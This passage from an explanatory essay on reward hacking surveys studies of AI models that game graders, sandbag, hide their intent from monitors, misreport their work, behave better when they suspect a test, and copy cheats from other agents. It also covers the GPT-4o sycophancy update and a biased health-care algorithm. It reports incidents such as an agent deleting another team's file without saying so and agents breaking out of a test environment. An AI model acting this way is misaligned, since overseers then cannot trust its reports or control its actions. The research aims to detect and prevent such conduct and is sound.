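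Later work suggests that inoculation can leave a similar gap. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that common remedies can hide misconduct that reappears when certain cues are present in the context. Højmark and colleagues cite this finding and therefore describe inoculation as only a partial remedy. Inoculation also leaves designers with a robot that hides dirt, even if the robot does nothing worse.

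MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often it happens in normal development. They supplied the cheats in advance, and standard safety tests could still detect the resulting misconduct. But interest in the mechanism has grown. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company attributed the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and pointed to early research on reward-seeking as part of its response.

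### Learning to predict the grader

A system has to learn something about its grader before it can deliberately exploit it, and designers might be able to detect that knowledge before the exploitation begins. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* studies this process in a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers trained the model on 3,200 programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For instance, a program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passed every comparison with the right answer. The researchers measured true performance with a complete set of tests that they did not use in training.

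The share of programs that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the rate of cheating rose to nearly 65%.

At each checkpoint, the researchers also showed the model finished programs and asked whether they solved the problem, whether they would pass the tests, and why a wrong program might pass. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting which programs would pass, and finally at explaining how to exploit the difference between the two. All three abilities improved before cheating became common. Among checkpoints that rarely cheated, higher scores on these questions predicted more cheating later.

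The model's answers to one sorting problem show the change. At step 20 it sorted the list. At step 40 it used the object that equals everything and seemed to think this was a proper solution. At step 80 it was unsure. By step 140 it wrote that the program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it.

When the researchers closed the loopholes the model was using, it switched to others that still earned reward. When they rewarded true performance instead, visible cheating fell, but the model retained information about the tests and soon cheated again after they restored the flawed reward. Removing the patterns associated with this information from the model's internal activity reduced cheating and left most of its coding ability intact, which suggests that the information helped cause the cheating.

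A model can know what a grader checks without misbehaving, just as a conscientious programmer knows what the tests cover. The questions test for this knowledge, whereas the experiment with opposed beliefs tests whether a model acts on it against other people's wishes. A designer could use the questions as an early warning during training and the contrastive method to find out how serious the warning is. The evidence that the questions work as an early warning comes from environments with deliberate loopholes, so false alarms might be more common in ordinary training.

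### What written reasoning can reveal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their motive sometimes appears in it. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for an odd number and shown data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. It wrote that it would disregard the request, and gave an even number. They also cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

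Reasoning like this is strong evidence when it appears, but its absence is harder to interpret. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of the grader. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

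Training can widen the difference between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat.

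A designer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the model scored worse for openly describing a shortcut than for staying silent about it, so it learned to stay silent, just as a robot that lost points for reporting broken vases would learn to stop reporting them. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, even if this means giving up some improvement in its behaviour.

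Designers should keep the model's reasoning out of the reward and use it to investigate. If a monitor finds a cheat in the reasoning, they can repair the environment that rewarded it. Training still rewards cheats the monitor misses, so it may still put some pressure on the model to leave cheating out of its reasoning, but much less than a direct penalty would. Designers also need a separate way to detect shortcuts, such as comparing the model's code with its claims, or they won't notice when the reasoning stops revealing them.

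### Testing finished models with an optional shortcut

Outside researchers usually have no access to training, so they give finished models a chance to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes three machine learning tasks, each with a built-in shortcut. An AI agent has to improve its score on a public test set, and the researchers then check its solution on a hidden set where the shortcut doesn't work.

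In one task, the agent predicts a number for samples that come from a group of entities, such as users or devices. The number is

learnable signal + entity's own offset + noise.

In the first task, an agent can learn the signal from the data, but nothing in the data predicts the offset of an unfamiliar entity. Because the same entities appear in the training and public sets, an agent can look up each one's past values and recover its offset. This greatly improves the public score but doesn't help on the hidden set, which contains new entities. In the second task, the training set contains hidden near-copies of the public samples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that it can't do better than 50%.

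Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the results as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities and 72.5% on the one with near-copies, but only 16.3% on the coin flips. In half of the runs, the researchers added a rule that warned against such shortcuts.

| Model | Cheating without the rule | Cheating with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
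| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they logged it made no difference either. Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause of the cheating. In runs that both judges classified as cheating, six of the seven models nearly always showed some awareness of the problem, for instance by naming the shortcut. DeepSeek often presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

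Newer models have replaced all seven of these. What counts as cheating is also partly a matter of convention. Using data from repeated users to predict their future behaviour can be good practice if the same users will return. But the agents had a rule that identified overlap between entities as a problem here, and most still relied on that overlap.

Warnings can work better when they state more clearly what is forbidden. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and reviewed all 1,518 attempts. Cheating, which mostly meant finding published solutions online, fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with a list of forbidden acts and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when warned. Some of the cheating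 moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, which suggests that a model can follow such a list while still defeating its purpose.

### How little a low rate can prove

Rates for the newest models are often much lower. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each one's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

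A spread that wide helps anyone choosing a model. It also shows that agents can be capable without cheating often. But a model can get a low cheating rate in several ways, and some of them have little to do with honesty.

An agent can have a low cheating rate because it did little work. In BaitBench, Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest cheating rate, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs in which it did record experiments.

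The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thoroughly people look for it. Kouremetis points out that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same family of cybersecurity challenges. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and methods differed, but the models alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

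An average cheating rate can hide differences between scenarios. An overall rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. Someone whose work resembles that one scenario needs to know which. Small samples also make the rate itself uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs, and even if the agent never cheated in 125 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 2.4%.

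The rate also counts every cheat equally, so one very harmful incident in 10,000 runs would barely change it. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. That could do far more harm than a skipped test. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

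Finally, these tests mostly observe one agent at a time, but Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents which rarely cheat alone often copy a teammate's cheat.

### Behaving better when told about a test

The most serious reason to doubt a low cheating rate is that the model may have recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the researcher peralice added one line to the prompt of an environment with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

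If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspects a test without being told, the 34% figure may understate how often it cheats when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose it suspected a test in half of the unlabelled runs and cheated in 7% of those. For the average to be 34%, it must have cheated in 61% of the others, slightly more than Fable 5.1 did overall. Nobody knows the true share, so this example only shows how large the understatement could be.

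Unprompted suspicion does seem to be common in closely related models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

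The result for Fable 5.2 looks like reward-seeking, but a line about measuring behaviour might simply remind a model that already means to do the task properly to take care. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar with their early o3 checkpoint, which broke fewer promises after reading documents about honesty, whether or not the grader favoured honesty. A better test would be to tell Fable that the benchmark rewards finishing by any means, and training it to believe this would be better still.

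peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single environment. The rest of the investigation is instructive all the same. Across a larger set of environments with planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same rate. At first, some of the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like false alarms, because Fable's explanations were so reasonable. On closer inspection, Fable had described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code.

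Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary coding benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice concludes that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is limited to recognisable planted shortcuts. If that holds up, developers will need tests that look like normal work, and records of real use are one source. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent severely overstated its success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about another 2%.

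### Why falling rates do not settle the argument

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

A more hopeful reading is that training may be able to remove the habits it can create. Cheating has become much rarer in some leading models. In June 2026, METR reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model in its tests. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's tests. The tests differ, but Fable also improved between versions on the same environment, even without the added line. Developers have also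 found causes they can act on, such as faulty environments, and remedies that work at least partly.

A model's rate of cheating may fall because it has come to care more about the task or because it has become better at guessing when somebody is checking. To tell these apart, researchers can test how the model behaves when it believes that cheating would be rewarded and that only the people it works for would object. The late o3 checkpoint did badly on a test of this kind, but it had no safety training, so its result is weak evidence about models that have had a lot of it.

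The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that developers can make cheating rare in situations that resemble their tests. This is useful because most harm from today's agents probably comes from ordinary carelessness and shortcuts. The evidence doesn't yet show that developers can make a model pursue the task rather than its score, and Anthropic warns that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Developers could narrow the disagreement by running the opposed-belief test on released models as well as training checkpoints, and by publishing how much each model's rate of cheating changes when it believes it is being tested.

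## Deploying a system trained on a proxy to many users

A failure rate that looks low in testing can still cause a lot of harm once a developer releases the system widely. Suppose a cleaning robot works every weeknight and throws away something valuable one night in 1,000. An office with one robot would lose an item about every four years, and might well be happy with the robot. If the manufacturer sells 100,000 of them, they will throw away about 100 valuable items a night.

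The capacity for careful evaluation doesn't grow with the number of robots. A manufacturer that can afford 1,000 inspections a night could check every visit by 1,000 robots, but only 1% of the visits by 100,000. Random inspections would then catch an average of one of the 100 losses each night, and none on 37% of nights. To reduce the total to one loss a night, the robots would have to be 100 times as reliable. The manufacturer would need about 300,000 inspections without a single loss to be 95% confident of that, which would take 300 nights.

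A large fleet makes faults easier to discover. With 1,000 random inspections a night, an inspector would probably see a valuable in the bin within three nights, and people who lose phones complain. But by then the robots would have thrown away 300 valuables, and some losses are ones that neither inspectors nor owners would trace to the robot.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. With that many users, a serious mistake that affected one in 100,000 each week would have reached 5,000 people a week.

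### Copies that fail together

The losses may not be a steady 100 a night, because every robot runs the same policy. Suppose a shop starts selling earphones in a case that looks like crumpled foil, and any given policy has a 1% chance of mistaking it for rubbish. If the 100,000 offices used 100 different policies with independent faults, we would expect about 1,000 robots to throw the earphones away. If they all use one policy, there is a 99% chance that no robot does and a 1% chance that every robot does.

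The average loss is the same, but the second arrangement is harder to prepare for. It also rules out some checks, because a second copy of the robot that looked through the bin would make the same mistake about the earphones. But a single correction fixes every copy.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault that spread in this way. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

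A faulty reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality changed the model for all users. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Still, a third of the mentions appeared in those other responses. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with or without instructions to be nerdy, although only the nerdy answers earned the reward.

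Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and users found them odd enough to report, but OpenAI still took months to find the cause. A shared habit of leaving out inconvenient facts would be much harder to spot.

### Good averages and a badly treated minority

A fault can also affect only some users, so the average over all users may improve while those users suffer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this result in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

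In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, about problems such as being tempted to take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly. A few were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could earn good ratings from them by harmful means, in this case by encouraging behavior such as drug use. The chatbot also received some background on each user's character.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice. An overall approval rate would not reveal this. Suppose, for illustration, that sound advice earns approval from 80% of ordinary users and 10% of gameable ones. If the chatbot starts to encourage the gameable users and 90% of them approve, average approval rises from 78.6% to 80.2%, so a developer who compared the two versions by that average would release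 the harmful one.

Standard tests also failed to detect the misbehaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original model for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. The tests covered general behaviour, but the model misbehaved only in response to signs of a gameable user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
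- They had another language model remove harmful-looking conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With it, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip.

The evidence is limited because no real people took part. The researchers also wrote the users' backgrounds so that gullible users sounded gullible, although they report that the result did not depend on this. The experiment shows that a model will learn to find and exploit a small group of users if that group's ratings reward it. It provides little evidence about how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour when all the users were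 gameable, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

### When health cost stood for health need

An average can hide how a system treats one group, even when the system wasn't trained to please anyone. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to decide who needs one. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to roughly 200 million people a year in 2019.

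That year, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for a decision.

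The tool was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost is a natural proxy because insurers already record it and sicker patients usually cost more. At the same level of illness, however, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to poorer relations between Black patients and the health system. The tool therefore underestimated the needs of patients who had received less care.

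A designer who checked the tool against its own proxy, cost, would have found nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White patient, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8 for White patients. Excluding race from the software's inputs did not prevent this disparity.

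The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome that each predicted.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

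The choice between the three tools nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients who qualify, even though all three look reasonable in the first two columns of figures. The paper's best-known estimate shows a larger effect. If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of qualifying, the Black share of the automatic group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new label alone could achieve.

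Human review corrected little. Doctors saw the scores and made the final decisions, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The two teams then replaced the cost label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same model and input data.

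Within days, New York's financial and health regulators sent UnitedHealth a letter telling it to show that the tool, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Later work suggests that such a fault can be found without a national dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the same three outcomes using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and could identify which would be least biased.

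The manufacturer could have made the central comparison before selling the tool. Doing so required a second measure of health, broken down by group, and someone with a reason to check it.

### When use of the system changes the proxy

The proxy in the health-care case was wrong from the start, but a proxy can also get worse because people are using the system. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type. Suppose two ads are equally good, and each gets 10 clicks per 1,000 views in small type and 15 in large type. On the first day, by chance, one gets 11 clicks and the other 9. The system enlarges the first, which then gets 15 clicks to the other's 10, and the data make it look 50% better. More data of the same kind would only increase the system's confidence in this false difference. The designers could break the feedback loop by choosing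 the type size at random for a small share of views.

Complaints about the office robots could create a similar loop. If the staff in some offices lose a few things and stop using the robot, they also stop complaining. The manufacturer then retrains the policy on feedback from the remaining offices, where people are tidy or don't mind, and the complaint rate falls even though the robot hasn't improved.

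Mentions of goblins spread in OpenAI's models partly through a loop of this kind. The company had used its models' answers as examples for further training, and some contained the rewarded words. Each round made the model more likely to use them. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it still overused the words even though it never included the personality.

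### Cheats that pass from agent to agent

AI agents working in teams can pass a shortcut to one another without any training. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told them not to use tricks to get past the tests and to report any task they could not complete. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

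When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat broke it, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The 94% figure comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in a different study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

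Agents treat the label as a kind of permission. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which is still high. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test, and the honest code in these experiments never passed it.

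In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share who cheated stayed at 12%.

Warnings worked much better if they came before the check accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when they could see an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when they could see one that the check had accepted. Renascence describes a similar outcome in a Google DeepMind study of research agents. Once agents saw that an exploit went unpunished, they "solved" every remaining problem with fake proofs within 27 minutes. Other agents protested but could not enforce the rules.

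The test conditions favoured cheating, since no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also did not always last. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

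Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents get an acceptance reversed. Removing a rejected cheat from the shared record also seems sensible, although Vaid did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that involved several of these problems at once. It is the best-known release of a model that had learned to please its users. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

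OpenAI trains its chat models with a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

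This can happen even when the primary signal is sound. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The preference switches when the primary signal's weight drops below two thirds, and a designer who had tested only small changes to the old weight would not have predicted the switch. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

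Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

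The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a test on the same signal could show that the training had worked, but not that the signal was good. The testers' unease was the only warning that did not depend on that signal.

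By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had therefore been available to all users for about two days before the first repair and about four days before it was fully replaced.

OpenAI promised several changes:

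- Problems with honesty, reliability and personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

In its first statement, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

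Letting qualitative doubts stop a release seems the most valuable of these, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Testing with volunteers is less reassuring, because people who sign up to test a chatbot may differ from the users most at risk from it. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but a user who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot might report being satisfied for a long time.

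Much more serious allegations about GPT-4o followed in November 2025, when two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The organisations allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to a summary of an Associated Press report on the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. More suits came in 2026. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes one by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

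No court has established these claims, and they cover far more than the four days in April, so they can't show what the thumbs-up reward caused. But they describe the sort of harm that average ratings would miss, because it falls on a few people in crisis who may value the conversations at the time. For the same reason, a newer model's good score on a general sycophancy test would be only weak evidence that it avoids this harm. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to target vulnerable users scored the same as the original on such tests.

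### Releasing in stages

Some of these faults appear only in real use, so longer laboratory testing would not find them. Developers can limit the damage by starting with few users and adding more in steps. The table shows a possible plan for the office robots, assuming that they really throw away a valuable item once in 1,000 nights and that the manufacturer can make 1,000 inspections a night.

| Robots | Nights | Share of visits inspected | Valuables lost | Chance that inspectors see a loss |
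|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 100% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 10% | 70 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | Each night | 1% | 100 | 63% |

The main advantage of the early stages is that careful evaluation can cover everything. With 3,000 inspections, the manufacturer has a 95% chance of finding the fault whether it has deployed 1,000 robots or 100,000, but three people lose something in the first case and 300 in the second. Going from 1,000 robots to 10,000 doesn't improve the chance of finding this particular fault, but it is still worthwhile because a larger group includes more kinds of office and more unfamiliar objects.

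Before the first stage, the developer should settle four matters in writing.

1. **Who is harmed if the proxy is wrong?** The list should include people who give no feedback, such as visitors who leave a coat behind, and people whose feedback might reward the harm. The early stages should deliberately include offices where such people are common. If 2% of users are at special risk, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains only about 20 of theirs, so the developer should sample that group separately and report its results separately.

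2. **What would show the harm?** At least one measure should have played no part in training. For the robots, that could be an inspection of the bins, and for the health-care tool it was a count of illnesses. The developer should also keep some users on the old version, chosen at random, so that it can tell a better robot from a change in who complains. Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. People miss a phone by the next morning, but they may not look for a tax document until spring.

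3. **Who can stop the release, and on what evidence?** That person should not be the one responsible for launching on time. A rule agreed in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Suppose the manufacturer will accept one loss in 100,000 nights. With 1,000 robots over seven nights, robots that good would have a 7% chance of losing anything and a 0.2% chance of losing two things. One confirmed loss should therefore pause the release, and two should end it. A tester who thinks that something is off should also be able to pause it while somebody investigates.

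4. **How fast can the developer undo it?** The number of valuables lost is the nightly rate multiplied by the nights it takes to notice the fault and restore the old version. At 100 a night, noticing in seven nights and restoring in one costs 800 valuables, while noticing in two costs 300. The developer should keep the old version ready and practise switching back. It should also keep data from the faulty version out of later training, or the fault may return in the next model.

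Restoring the old policy does not recover a phone that the robots have already sent to the dump. If the offices keep their rubbish for a week before collection, owners can recover most of what the robots wrongly threw away. When such a delay is impossible, as with advice to someone in crisis, the early stages of deployment need to be smaller and inspected more closely.
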